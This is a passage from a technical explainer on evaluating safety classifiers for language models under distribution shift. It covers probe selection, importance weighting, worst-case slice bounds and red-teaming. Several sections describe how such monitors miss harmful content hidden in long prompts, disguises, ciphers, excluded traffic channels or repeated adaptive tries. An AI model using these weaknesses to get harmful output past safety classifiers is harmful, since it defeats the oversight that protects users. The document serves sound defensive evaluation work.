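| Attention | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.018 |
| Attention within small windows (finally selected) | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.022 |

The attention probe that did best on the test data had about half the loss of the one chosen using validation data. It also beat the chosen seed of every other architecture, but the researchers could not have identified it from the validation data. They suggest that a better mix of validation data might help. Some of the difference is probably luck, because picking the lowest of 100 noisy test losses underestimates the true loss, just as picking the lowest of 100 validation losses does.

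The researchers used validation data to choose the seeds but compared architectures on the test data. They selected the windowed probe because its test loss was reliably lower than that of the simpler probes, so its reported loss may be slightly too low. In a bootstrap over seeds, the windowed probe beat the attention probe more than 99.6% of the time, but this accounts only for variation between seeds. It doesn't show that the windowed probe would also win on a kind of prompt missing from the test data.

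The choice of weights matters too. Kramár and colleagues originally gave misses a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the resulting probes missed so many attacks. Under the old weights, the attention probe had a slightly lower test loss than a probe found by automated search (0.0094 against 0.0096), although it missed 92% of long attacks and the other probe missed 30%. A company could select carefully and still choose the wrong classifier if its weights don't reflect how much each kind of error matters to it.

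### Long prompts change the ranking

The nearly identical losses in the averaging linear probe's row of the table suggest that no random seed could fix it. It missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones. The attention probe learns how much weight to give each token (a word or piece of a word). Its failure is more interesting because the probe looked good on short prompts.

On the short test prompts, the attention probe had a false alarm rate of 0.3% and a miss rate of 10.0%, compared with 0.7% and 8.6% for the windowed probe. The validation formula gives 1.2% and 1.4% respectively, so a company that looked only at short prompts would choose the attention probe. On long attacks, however, the attention probe missed 87.9%, while the windowed probe missed 3.0%. The attention probe was also among the best on public datasets where training and test data had the same distribution.

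Training on long prompts could also have fixed the attention probe. When the researchers tried this, the probe missed only 1.3% of long attacks, but training cost 22 times as much. The windowed probe gets most of this benefit when trained on short prompts, because it uses the highest score from any window, however long the prompt is.

Classifiers that are themselves language models also miss harmful passages more often in long text. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid harmful passages in harmless Wikipedia text and tested 15 safety classifiers, counting strict and loose settings separately. As the text grew from about 250 to 32,000 words, the miss rate rose by an average of 50 percentage points.

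| Classifier | Miss rate, 250 words | Miss rate, 4,000 words | Miss rate, 32,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-7B | 8% | 13% | 50% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 12% | 37% | 56% |
| WildGuard-7B | 14% | 86% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 16% | 19% | 31% |

GPT-OSS-SafeGuard had the sixth-lowest miss rate on the shortest texts but the lowest on the longest. WildGuard ranked fourth on the shortest texts but was nearly useless on the longest, partly because it often gave answers that did not follow the required format, which Chen and colleagues counted as errors.

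To separate dilution from length, Chen and colleagues also filled the whole text with copies of the harmful passage. The share of harmful texts caught fell from 85% to 68%, whereas it fell from 76% to 25% when the filler was harmless. So dilution causes most of the drop, but length alone causes some of it. In six classifiers they examined more closely, the share of attention on the harmful passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its earlier level. Splitting the text into chunks, with settings that depended on the text's length, improved the average performance of these six by 22% across five benchmarks.

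### What an automated search gained

Kramár and colleagues also let a program search for architectures. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the best programs found so far, started from an attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs. The objective was the largest of several weighted error rates:

- 200 × the false alarm rate on ordinary prompts
- 40 × the false alarm rate on long prompts
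- 6.7 × the false alarm rate on security questions
- 4 × the miss rate on short attacks
- 4 × the miss rate on long attacks

(According to the main text, however, the objective left out false alarms on long prompts.) Because only the largest term counts, lowering an error rate that is already under control does not improve a design's score.

The search closed about half of the gap in test error between the attention probe and a perfect probe. The gain was smaller in the main comparison, which used different weights and retrained the designs. The final design had a test loss of 0.025, compared with 0.035 for the attention probe and 0.026 for the researchers' own windowed probe.

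| Test data | Attention probe | Early AlphaEvolve design | Final AlphaEvolve design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long attacks missed | 88% | 8% | 5% |
| Narrative attacks missed | 43% | 28% | 28% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2% | 42% | 11% |
| False alarms on long prompts | 0% | 1.1% | 1.7% |

The search optimized for detecting long attacks, among other things, and its two designs caught almost all of them. Both designs missed far more known jailbreaks, which were not in the objective, than the attention probe did. That looks like overfitting to the objective, but the designs missed fewer narrative attacks than the probe did, and those were not in the objective either. Each column shows results for a single chosen seed, so chance may explain part of the differences.

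Kramár and colleagues believe that much of the early progress in their search came from lucky random seeds. They reduced this noise by scoring each design on several seeds. In a separate search for better attack prompts, the scoring program counted a missing reply as a success, so AlphaEvolve sometimes found prompts long enough to crash the servers. The researchers recommend tracking extra measures that the search does not optimise, which might help a company notice a rise in missed jailbreaks.

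The search used some long prompts as validation data, even though the main comparison treats long prompts as new. The researchers think this did not distort the results much, because the designs also did well on other datasets with another language model. But the attention probe did just as well on those datasets, so those results can't show how much using long prompts in the search helped the designs.

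### Three rules for choosing under shift

A company that expects a shift has to decide which data to use for selecting a classifier. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared three selection rules on seven image datasets. Each dataset has several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, and the researchers held out one domain for testing and trained on the others. The accuracies below are for ordinary training, which minimises the average error over all training examples.

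| Selection rule | Assumption | Accuracy, all seven datasets | Accuracy without Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validate on held-out items from the training domains | New data resemble the training domains | 67.0% | 69.5% |
| Leave out each training domain in turn and average the results | Training and new domains are draws from one population of domains | 63.8% | 68.7% |
| Validate on items from the hidden test domain | Labelled data from the new domain are available | 68.9% | 70.7% |

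Leaving out whole domains gave the worst result. Most of the difference comes from Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset in which the relationship between image and label changes from one domain to another. Without it, the two rules that do not use the test domain are less than a point apart. Leaving out a domain also has disadvantages, since each model trains on fewer domains and the average covers only a few of them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warn that their result does not show that ordinary validation is the right choice in general.

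The selection rule can also change which training method looks best. On Colored MNIST, a method designed to find features with a stable relationship to the label scored 51.8% under ordinary validation, about the same as ordinary training at 52.0%. With selection on the test domain, it scored 70.2% and ordinary training scored 58.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore argue that a training method is incomplete without a selection rule. They don't consider selection on the test domain a valid benchmark, and limited it to 20 tries per method.

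A company can legitimately use labelled deployment data to choose a classifier, provided that it keeps other deployment data for the final test. If it has no labelled deployment data, leaving out whole sources seems safer for safety data, because random folds let a classifier score better by recognizing the source. But this method needs enough examples in each group. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the minority groups in all but one dataset had only two examples each. A long search can find a model that gets both right by chance, and validation accuracy averaged over groups was a poor guide to test accuracy.

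The score used to select a classifier also matters. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) compared saved checkpoints of a model by perplexity, a measure that rises when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. On familiar data, checkpoints with lower perplexity made better predictions. On shifted data, the most accurate checkpoint had one of the worst perplexities, because confident mistakes raise perplexity sharply. A company that selects probes by a similar loss could reject the one that makes the fewest mistakes.

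### Nested leave-one-dataset-out

Nested LODO applies nested cross-validation to whole datasets, using one held-out dataset for the estimate and another for selection. With 17 datasets, as in Fomin's benchmark, the steps are:

1. Set one dataset aside for the estimate.
2. For each setting, hold out one of the other 16 datasets, train on the remaining 15 and test on the one held out. Do this for all 16.
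3. Choose the setting with the best average over the 16 tests.
4. Train a classifier with that setting on all 16 datasets and test it on the dataset from step 1.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 until each of the 17 datasets has served for the estimate.
6. To get the classifier for deployment, run an ordinary LODO search over all 17 datasets and train on all of them with the winning setting.

Step 2 takes 17 × 16 = 272 fits per setting, compared with 17 for ordinary LODO. A search over 100 settings would need 27,200 fits, plus 17 for step 4. If the random seed is fixed, the company can halve the number of fits in step 2 to 136 per setting, because the classifier trained without datasets 3 and 8, for example, is the same whichever of the two is set aside for the estimate.

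Step 3 is harder with datasets that contain only one class. AUC is undefined for them, and a classifier that flags everything gets a perfect score on those with only harmful items. The company could average the miss rate over datasets with harmful items and the false alarm rate over datasets with harmless ones, then combine the two averages with weights like those for the Gemini probes.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used this scheme, holding out training domains for selection and another domain for testing. The scheme removes the bias caused by selection, but it would still give only 17 results with Fomin's datasets.

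### Why a threshold may not transfer

A classifier may need a different threshold for each source even if it ranks texts equally well on all of them. Suppose the company's scores, before the classifier converts them to the range from 0 to 1, follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for harmless outputs and 4.38 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.33 then gives the 1% false alarm rate and 2% miss rate.

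| Change on the new source | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% |
| All scores rise by 1 | 9% | 0.1% |
| All scores fall by 1 | 0.04% | 15% |

The AUC is 0.999 in every row, because moving all the scores together doesn't change their order.

A prompt's length can change its score. One of the Gemini probes has 20 components, each of which picks the highest-scoring token in the prompt. It wrongly flagged 1.1% of ordinary short prompts and 82% of long harmless ones, which averaged over 900,000 tokens. A longer prompt has more harmless tokens that could score highly. If each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of setting off a false alarm, a 1,000-token prompt would be wrongly flagged 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time.

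Because nearly all recent traffic is harmless, the company can use it to reset the threshold for each source or length and keep the false alarm rate at 1%. If all the scores have shifted by the same amount, this also brings the miss rate back to 2%. But if a new disguise lowers the scores of harmful traffic alone by 1, the false alarm rate stays at 1% while the miss rate rises to 15%, and the company would need labelled examples of the disguise to notice the rise.

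## Reweighting validation data toward expected or worst-case inputs

The invented company has 450 plain and 50 disguised harmful outputs in its validation data. If it expects nine in ten harmful outputs in deployment to be disguised, it can adjust for this without collecting new data by giving each disguised output more weight and each plain one less. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007) proposed this method in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation* and proved that its error estimate is almost right on average if the weights are correct.

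### From an average under P to an average under Q

Let e(x) be the chance that the classifier misses the harmful output x. The miss rate in deployment is the average of e(x) over Q. Multiplying and dividing each term by P(x) turns it into an average over P:

R(Q) = Σ Q(x) e(x) = Σ P(x) w(x) e(x), where w(x) = Q(x)/P(x)

The ratio w(x) is the importance weight of x. Importance-weighted cross-validation trains and tests models in the usual way, then multiplies each recorded error by its weight before averaging. At the company, plain outputs fall from 90% to 10% of the harmful ones, so each gets a weight of 1/9. Disguised outputs rise from 10% to 90% and get a weight of 9. The estimated miss rate is

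R̂(Q) = (4 × 1/9 + 6 × 9)/500 = 10.9%

compared with 2% without weights. Classifier B from the previous section, with its 9 plain and 2 disguised misses, gets 3.8%. Weighted cross-validation would therefore choose B, although its advantage comes from just four disguised outputs.

The proof by Sugiyama and colleagues covers leave-one-out cross-validation and holds for any loss, model and training method. It assumes that the weights are finite and known, and that the change is a covariate shift, in which labels keep their meaning. Reweighting cannot correct labels that follow an old policy.

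Weighting by a single attribute, such as whether an output is disguised, requires a stronger assumption. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), such weighting reproduces the deployment distribution only if items with the same attribute value are otherwise distributed as before. Future disguised outputs would have to resemble the 50 the company already has. If they all used new templates, which the classifier misses 30% of the time, the true miss rate would be 27%.

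Changes in the inputs and changes in how outcomes depend on them may well occur together. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) found both in data from two projects that tested the same hypotheses at many sites. The change in inputs, which researchers can measure without knowing the outcomes, put an upper limit on the other change. A company might not be able to rely on a similar limit, because attackers have a reason to keep the visible change small.

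The experiments by Sugiyama and colleagues were encouraging but small. In an artificial classification problem with 500 training points, they used cross-validation to decide how strongly to weight the training data. The average test error was 10.8% with weighted cross-validation, 13.2% with ordinary cross-validation and 9.0% with the best possible choice. On 14 sets of brain recordings, the weighted version did better on three, by 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points, and never did worse. These inputs had between two and six dimensions, whereas a probe may take thousands of activations as input.

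### How much data is left after weighting

Almost all of the 10.9% comes from six missed outputs, each of which now counts 81 times as much as a plain one. The effective sample size measures how much precision this costs:

n_eff = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ² = 500² / (450 × 1/81 + 50 × 81) ≈ 62

The company's 500 weighted outputs therefore give an estimate about as precise as 62 harmful outputs drawn directly from deployment would. The 95% interval around 10.9% runs from roughly 3% to 19%. This estimate is still useful if harmful outputs are rare. If they make up 0.1% of traffic, the company would have to review about 62,000 outputs to find 62 harmful ones.

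Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, warn that this popular formula rests on several rough approximations. It uses only the weights, not the quantity being averaged, so it gives the same effective sample size for a miss rate as for average text length. For the company's miss rate, calculating the variance directly gives an effective sample size of about 57, which is close enough to the formula's 62.

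The formula can also give no sign of a complete failure. Its result never goes below 1, even when the true variance is infinite. If the company's validation data contained only plain outputs, all the weights would be equal and the formula would return the full 500, even though nine-tenths of the harmful outputs in deployment would be of a kind the company had never tested. The average weight is a better warning, because it should be 1 under P and would be 0.1 here.

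Developers can reduce the variance by capping large weights or by raising every weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) uses both techniques because learned weights are often unreliable. For the company, after dividing by the total weight, different powers give these results:

| λ | Weight of a plain output | Weight of a disguised output | Estimated miss rate | Effective sample size |
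|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.0% | 500 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 3 | 6.4% | 180 |
| 1 | 1/9 | 9 | 10.9% | 62 |

Setting λ = 0.5 gives the company a more precise estimate, but for a different deployment, one in which half of the harmful outputs are disguised. When weights are used for training, the best power depends on the size of the shift, the largest weights and how accurately developers can estimate them, according to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026). Nobody knows these quantities exactly in advance.

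A safer way to keep the effective sample size larger is to leave features that don't affect the errors out of the weighting. Suppose nine in ten validation outputs use American spelling and nine in ten deployment outputs use British spelling, whether or not they are disguised. If spelling has no effect on misses, weighting on it as well as on disguise leaves the expected estimate unchanged but cuts the effective sample size from 62 to about 8. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) proves a similar result for training in a simple model, where every shifted but irrelevant feature adds to the error from weighting.

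### Estimating the weights

Weights are most reliable when developers chose the sampling rates themselves. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) fits a detector on a sample that contains half of the ordinary safe texts and a fraction p of the unsafe ones. It gives the safe texts a weight of 2 and the unsafe ones a weight of 1/p, which restores the original proportions.

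For real deployment traffic the company has to estimate the ratio. Sugiyama and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to each set of inputs and divided one density by the other. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues (2007), in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift*, call estimating the two densities first a naive approach. A common alternative is to train a second classifier to tell the two sources apart:

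1. Combine n_P validation outputs with n_Q unlabelled deployment outputs.
2. Train a classifier to predict c(x), the probability that output x came from deployment.
3. Compute w(x) = (n_P/n_Q) × c(x)/(1 − c(x)).

With 10,000 validation outputs and 40,000 deployment outputs, an output with c(x) = 0.9 gets a weight of ¼ × 9, or 2.25. The deployment outputs need no harm labels because the second classifier only predicts where each output came from. But this means the weights are estimated from harmful and harmless outputs together. To get a miss rate, the company divides the total weight of the missed harmful validation outputs by the total weight of all harmful validation outputs. The division also cancels any change in how common harm is.

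Errors in c(x) matter most where the weights are large, so the company's weights are least accurate for the outputs that most affect the estimate. If both sources supply equally many outputs, changing c(x) from 10% to 12% raises the weight from 0.11 to 0.14. Changing it from 90% to 92% raises the weight from 9 to 11.5, and changing it from 97% to 99% raises the weight from 32 to 99.

A very accurate source classifier is a problem for the same reason. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) found in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* that a classifier can separate two distributions almost perfectly and still estimate their ratio badly. This happened when the average logarithm of the ratio exceeded about 20, which corresponds to a typical ratio of around 500 million. In a one-dimensional example, 10,000 samples were too few to get close to the right answer, and the estimate improved only linearly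 as the sample size grew exponentially. They address this by building a chain of intermediate datasets and multiplying the ratios between neighbours, but the method still assumes that the distributions overlap. Fomin's classifier identified the source of a prompt correctly 89% of the time, which suggests that weights between safety datasets could be hard to estimate.

*Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) computes weights from a neural network's learned features rather than the raw inputs. Images or texts from two sources may hardly overlap as raw data but still overlap in their features, so the weights vary less. However, the correction then works only if outputs with the same features are equally likely to be missed in both settings. Suppose a network represents plain and disguised outputs identically, but a later part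 of the system misses more of the disguised ones. Every weight would be 1, and the company would again get 2%.

Before using any estimated weights, the company can plot the logs of the ratios for both sources. *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) recommends this simple check because the values become extreme when the distributions barely overlap.

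### When no weight is correct

The identity requires P(x) to be above zero wherever Q(x) is, which is called the support condition. Suppose 5% of harmful outputs in deployment are written in a cipher that is absent from P. Their weight would be 0.05 divided by zero. The validation data contain no such outputs, so the sum omits them. Sugiyama and colleagues acknowledge this limit by describing their method as "weak" extrapolation, meaning prediction where training examples are few but present.

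If the other 95% of harmful outputs have the expected mix, the company can still bound the overall miss rate. The classifier might catch all of the ciphers or miss all of them, so the miss rate is between 0.95 × 10.9% = 10.3% and 10.3% + 5% = 15.3%. But to calculate this, the company would need to know that ciphers make up 5% of harmful outputs, which it can't learn from the validation data.

Even with full support, past traffic gives out-of-date weights. If half of last month's harmful outputs were disguised, the company would estimate a miss rate of 6.4%. Attackers who noticed that disguises worked could raise that share to 90% by the time the company finished its calculation. The weights also describe attacks on the old classifier, not on its replacement. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), which proposes a way to adapt deployed safety classifiers, gives changing usage and adapting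 adversaries as reasons the classifiers' verdicts get worse.

The traffic a company can analyse may also omit some of the traffic it needs to know about. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) forecasts how often new GPT-5-series models will misbehave, using ChatGPT conversations from users who permit this use of their data. Most of its experiments exclude temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attachments and traffic from developers' own programs, and it acknowledges that its estimates mainly represent the remaining traffic. Weights from such a sample would have the same limitation, and an attacker can easily choose an excluded channel.

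### Letting an adversary choose the weights

If the company cannot predict the future mix, it can ask how bad the miss rate would be under the worst mix. Take a slice that holds a share a of the harmful validation distribution. Since the misses inside the slice cannot exceed all the misses,

R(P) = a × R(slice) + (1 − a) × R(rest) ≥ a × R(slice)

and therefore

R(slice) ≤ R(P)/a

With an overall miss rate of 2%, the miss rate could be as high as 40% on a slice containing 5% of the data, and 100% on a slice containing 2%. At the company, a 5% slice is 25 outputs, which could include all ten misses, while a 2% slice is ten outputs, all of which could be misses. Sampling error weakens the guarantee. If the overall miss rate is 3.4%, the upper end of one of the company's earlier intervals, the miss rate on a 5% slice could be as high as 68%.

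The bound is pessimistic because it lets the adversary select individual outputs after seeing which ones the classifier missed. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, make it less so by having the developers choose a set of attributes Z, such as length, language or disguise. The adversary can select slices only by these attributes. If μ(Z) is the expected miss rate for outputs with attributes Z, the worst slice of size a consists of the outputs with the highest μ(Z), and its miss rate is

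W(a) = the average of μ(Z) over the worst share a

Finance researchers call this quantity conditional value-at-risk. Li and colleagues prove that no slice larger than a can do worse. Using disguise as the only attribute, and treating the observed rates of 0.9% and 12% as exact, the company gets these figures:

| Smallest slice allowed | Bound for any slice | Worst slice by disguise |
|---|---|---|
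| 100% | 2% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 4% | 3.1% |
| 20% | 10% | 6.4% |
| 10% | 20% | 12% |
| 5% | 40% | 12% |
| 2% | 100% | 12% |

The last column stops at 12% because the adversary cannot distinguish one disguised output from another. If Z also includes the template, a 2% slice has a 90% miss rate, because the classifier missed nine of the ten outputs from one template when the company held out templates one at a time. A company can therefore make its classifier look robust by leaving out of Z the attribute on which it fails.

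It can also set the highest miss rate it would accept and find the smallest slice size for which W(a) stays below that rate. Li and colleagues call this size a certificate of robustness. With disguise as the only attribute and a limit of 10%, the certificate is about 12% of the harmful outputs. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, similarly look for the smallest shift that makes performance unacceptable. This avoids guessing the size of the shift, but they show that estimates need more data when the loss of performance in question is large.

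### Estimating the worst slice

With many attributes, μ(Z) is unknown, because each labelled output shows only a single miss or catch. Li and colleagues estimate it with another form of cross-validation:

1. Split the labelled outputs into folds and set one aside.
2. On the rest, train an error model that predicts μ(Z), the chance that the safety classifier misses an output with attributes Z.
3. Find the threshold above which the worst share a of the predictions lies.
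4. On the fold set aside, average the predictions above the threshold, then add the average difference between the actual misses and the predictions for those outputs.
5. Repeat for each fold and average the results.

Without the addition in step 4, the error model's mistakes would directly affect the estimate. The corrected figure is, in effect, the actual miss rate among the held-out outputs that the error model predicts are riskiest. If the error model is weak, this slice tends not to be the worst one, and the estimate is then too low.

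The possible error also grows in proportion to 1/a. Li and colleagues assume a fixed classifier tested on data it did not train on. Ten-fold cross-validation does not meet this assumption because it trains ten different models. If the company instead tests on a held-out 20% of its data, it has 100 harmful outputs, and a 5% slice contains only five.

Their experiments suggest that the estimate can help developers choose a model. They compared four classifiers of satellite images that had similar accuracy, between 59% and 61%, on images taken up to 2013. The model with the best estimated worst-slice loss was first trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, and it did not have the best average loss. It also had the highest accuracy on images from 2016 to 2018, at 56% compared with 51% to 53% for the others, and its lead was larger on images from Africa. This is one comparison, and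 earlier research had given reasons to expect that model to be robust.

In another test, Li and colleagues examined predictions of the correct dose of the blood thinner warfarin for 4,788 patients. For all four models, the error on the worst 5% was up to six times the average, so a simple linear model was no less robust than the more complex ones. The estimate gave no reason to change models, but it usefully showed that every model did badly on some patients.

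Subbaswamy and Adams (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, let developers specify which parts of the distribution can change. For example, the company could let the share of disguised outputs vary within each topic while keeping the mix of topics fixed. This rules out many implausible worst cases. Li and colleagues dispute the method's statistical correction and report errors in its proof.

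### Why worst-case bounds do not reach new attacks

Li and colleagues show that their worst-slice measure belongs to a broader family of distributionally robust bounds. Each takes the highest average error over a set of distributions:

sup over Q in 𝒬 of R(Q)

Here 𝒬 is the set of shifts the developers want to prepare for, and "sup" means the highest value over that set. In the family Li and colleagues study, every Q gives zero probability to anything that has zero probability under P, so the adversary can reweight the attacks in the validation distribution but cannot add new ones. Even the bound of 100% on a 2% slice does not apply to ciphers if P contains none. It also doesn't limit an adaptive attacker who keeps repeating one successful input.

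Other bounds allow the inputs themselves to change, as well as their weights. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) measures the smallest combination of input corruption and reweighting that raises the error to a chosen level. These bounds can include inputs outside the support of P, but only those within a chosen distance of it.

*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tests bounds of this kind on photographs. It calibrates several methods on 1,000 clean images and applies them to corrupted versions of 49,000 others. The method that did not allow for shift failed at every level of corruption. The best of the others kept its guarantee at the two mildest levels, but all of them got worse as the corruption increased. Allowing for a larger shift gives more protection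 but makes the predictions less informative.

A distance measure is harder to choose for text than for blurred photographs. An attacker can rewrite a request as a story, changing every word but keeping its meaning. A bound that covers only small edits would not cover such a rewrite, while one that allows every word to change would cover almost any text and give a limit close to 100%.

Training for robustness has a related limit. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) studies linear models whose future inputs may shift in directions that never appeared in training, so the training data only partly determine the worst-case error. Methods that rely on stable relationships between features and labels then lose much of their advantage, and they lose more as the shifts grow larger or more of them are new. If nobody at the company has tried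 a particular cipher, the validation data can't narrow the classifier's error rate on it to any range smaller than 0% to 100%.

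## Testing against inputs written to fool the classifier

The invented company can find out how its classifier handles ciphers, or any other disguise missing from its data, by having people or programs write disguised inputs and test them on the classifier. The measured miss rate depends on who attacks, how many tries they get and whether they can change their approach after a failure.

### Adversarial risk

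Adversarial risk is the expected worst loss over a permitted set of changes to each input. When the loss is a miss, this is

R_adv = the average, over harmful outputs x from P, of max e(x′) over all x′ in S(x)

Here S(x) is the set of permitted versions of x, and e(x′) is 1 if the classifier lets version x′ through and 0 otherwise. For text, S(x) might contain every rewording that still gives the attacker the harmful information. The original output is one of the permitted versions, so adversarial risk is at least as high as the ordinary miss rate.

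Nobody can try every rewording. Suppose a program tries 20 rewordings of each of the company's 500 harmful outputs, and for 60 outputs (12%) at least one gets past the classifier. A second program succeeds on 45 outputs, including 25 on which the first failed, so together they succeed on 85 (17%). More attacks could raise that figure but never lower it, because an output counts as missed if any version gets through. Trying a finite number of rewordings therefore gives only a lower bound, and the true figure for these 500 outputs could be anywhere from 17% to 100%.

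The bound holds only if the versions that fool the classifier are still harmful. A judge model is a language model that labels items as harmful or harmless in place of a human. It can mislabel useless text as a harmful answer, which makes the measured rate too high.

The bound can be loose, as research on image classifiers shows. In *AUTO-ART*, Talluri (2026) reports that Croce and Hein retested more than 50 models designed to resist attack. Their stronger attacks lowered the measured accuracy in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points.

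Two tests can also produce different rates because they measure different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that an attack success rate estimates a probability, which testers should define before they compare rates. The definition has to state the attackers' goals and resources, what counts as success, and how the testers combine repeated tries. Comparing success on a single try with success within 50 tries is like comparing three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another.

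### Fixed sets, responsive tests and expert red-teaming

Red-teaming means attacking a system on its developer's behalf to find its weaknesses. Some tests let the attackers choose their methods, while others only replay old attacks.

| Test | Result | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial test set: a fixed collection of inputs written or selected to make a classifier fail | Miss rate on those inputs | Comparing classifiers on known attacks, and checking that a new version still catches them |
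| Responsive test: people or programs adjust their attacks to the classifier's reactions | Share of requests that get through within a set number of tries, or average time per failure | A lower bound on adversarial risk for that amount of effort |
| Open-ended expert red-teaming: experts choose their own methods and may attack any part of the system | A list of failures and the effort behind each | A rough idea of what similar experts could achieve with similar effort |

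Fixed test sets are quick to run and repeatable. Every classifier faces the same inputs, so a difference in miss rate cannot come from one having faced more skilled attackers. Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 stored red-teaming exchanges to compare training methods, numbers of network layers and combinations of classifiers, because hiring people to attack every variant would have taken far too long. They used only exchanges from red-teamers whose work had never entered the training data, which amounts to a split grouped by author.

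Fixed test sets become outdated as attackers adopt new methods. Developers can also tune to a fixed set without training on it. For example, Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for combining two classifiers by minimising attack success on the test set. Equal weights did almost as well for their best combination, so the bias was probably small. They warn that developers who rely only on synthetic benchmarks can overfit to a limited set of cases. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to bypass 12 recent defences. The attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of them, although the original evaluations of most of the defences had found attack success rates near zero.

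A company can still reasonably use a fixed set to reject bad candidates quickly.

### Attacks inside cross-validation

The company can combine attacks with cross-validation to estimate how well its training method resists them:

1. Split the labelled outputs into folds, keeping each template in a single fold. Put any stored attack in the same fold as the output it came from.
2. Set one fold aside and train a classifier on the others. If the company uses adversarial training, which means training on successful attacks, it generates those attacks from the training folds only.
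3. Attack this classifier, starting from the harmful outputs in the fold set aside, with the same number of tries for each.
4. Record whether any try gets through.
5. Repeat for every fold and average the results.

In step 3, the attack has to target each fold's own model. If the company instead attacks only the eleventh model, the one it will deploy, and replays the successful texts on the other ten, it tests those ten on a fixed set of texts that weren't written to fool them. Some texts will fail only because each model makes slightly different mistakes, so the average success rate will probably be too low.

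The company should keep the attack methods it uses to choose settings out of the final test. If it has four attack programs and picks the setting that best resists three of them, that setting may work especially well against those three. The company can then test the setting against the fourth program in the outer folds of a nested cross-validation. Repeating this with each program held out in turn gives a worst result as well as an average.

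Anthropic tested classifiers on held-out attack methods, though without folds. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on synthetic conversations, some of which imitated known jailbreaks. They then tested a chatbot guarded by these classifiers on 5,681 attempts built with methods left out of that imitation step. The guarded chatbot blocked over 95% of the attempts, compared with 14% for the chatbot alone. However, they set the classifiers' thresholds to catch as much as possible of their jailbreak dataset. The paper doesn't make clear whether that dataset included the held-out attempts. If it did, the 95% is slightly optimistic.

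Attacking every fold is practical for programs but rarely for people. With 100 tries for each of 500 harmful outputs, a program needs 50,000 tries to test one setting and 5 million to test 100 settings. If a human tester needs half an hour to find a failure, finding 20 in each of ten models takes 100 hours. The company can instead use the 80/20 split described earlier and have people attack only the model it will deploy.

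Attacks collected against one classifier are a poor basis for ranking it against others. Suppose testers gather 100 disguised outputs that classifier A misses, so A's miss rate on the collection is 100%. Classifier B might miss only 60 of them and look better, even if it misses just as many disguised outputs overall.

A milder version of this bias appears when a model selects the test items. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) filtered test sets to make them hard for one language model and then ranked other models on what remained. On two benchmarks of sentence reasoning, the scores bunched between about 35% and 45%, so a few items could change a model's rank. The filtered sets could also be unfairly hard for models that shared a base model with the one used for filtering. Testing a company's new classifier on its old one's failures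 would put the new one at a disadvantage if both were fine-tuned from the same base model.

### Repeated tries

If each try gets through with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of N tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

At 2% per try, 100 tries succeed with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%.

Real tries often depend on each other. A fixed classifier gives identical text the same score every time, so sending one text 100 times works no better than sending it once. Even when the wording varies, some harmful requests are easier to get through than others. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this by giving each request its own success probability, drawn from a Beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1). Tries on the same request are independent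 once its probability is fixed. The share of requests that resist all N tries is then

Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N)]

where Γ extends the factorial to fractions, and α and β set the shape of the curve. The average success probability is α/(α + β), so α = 0.4 and β = 19.6 again give 2% per try.

| Tries per request | Independent, 2% for every request | Success probability varies between requests | Same result every time |
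|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 15% | 2% |
| 100 | 87% | 52% | 2% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 80% | 2% |

Variation between requests lowers the success rate because the easy requests get through early and most later tries go to the hard ones. When the number of tries, N, is large, the share of requests that have not yet gotten through shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). With α = 0.4, halving that share takes about 5.7 times as many tries.

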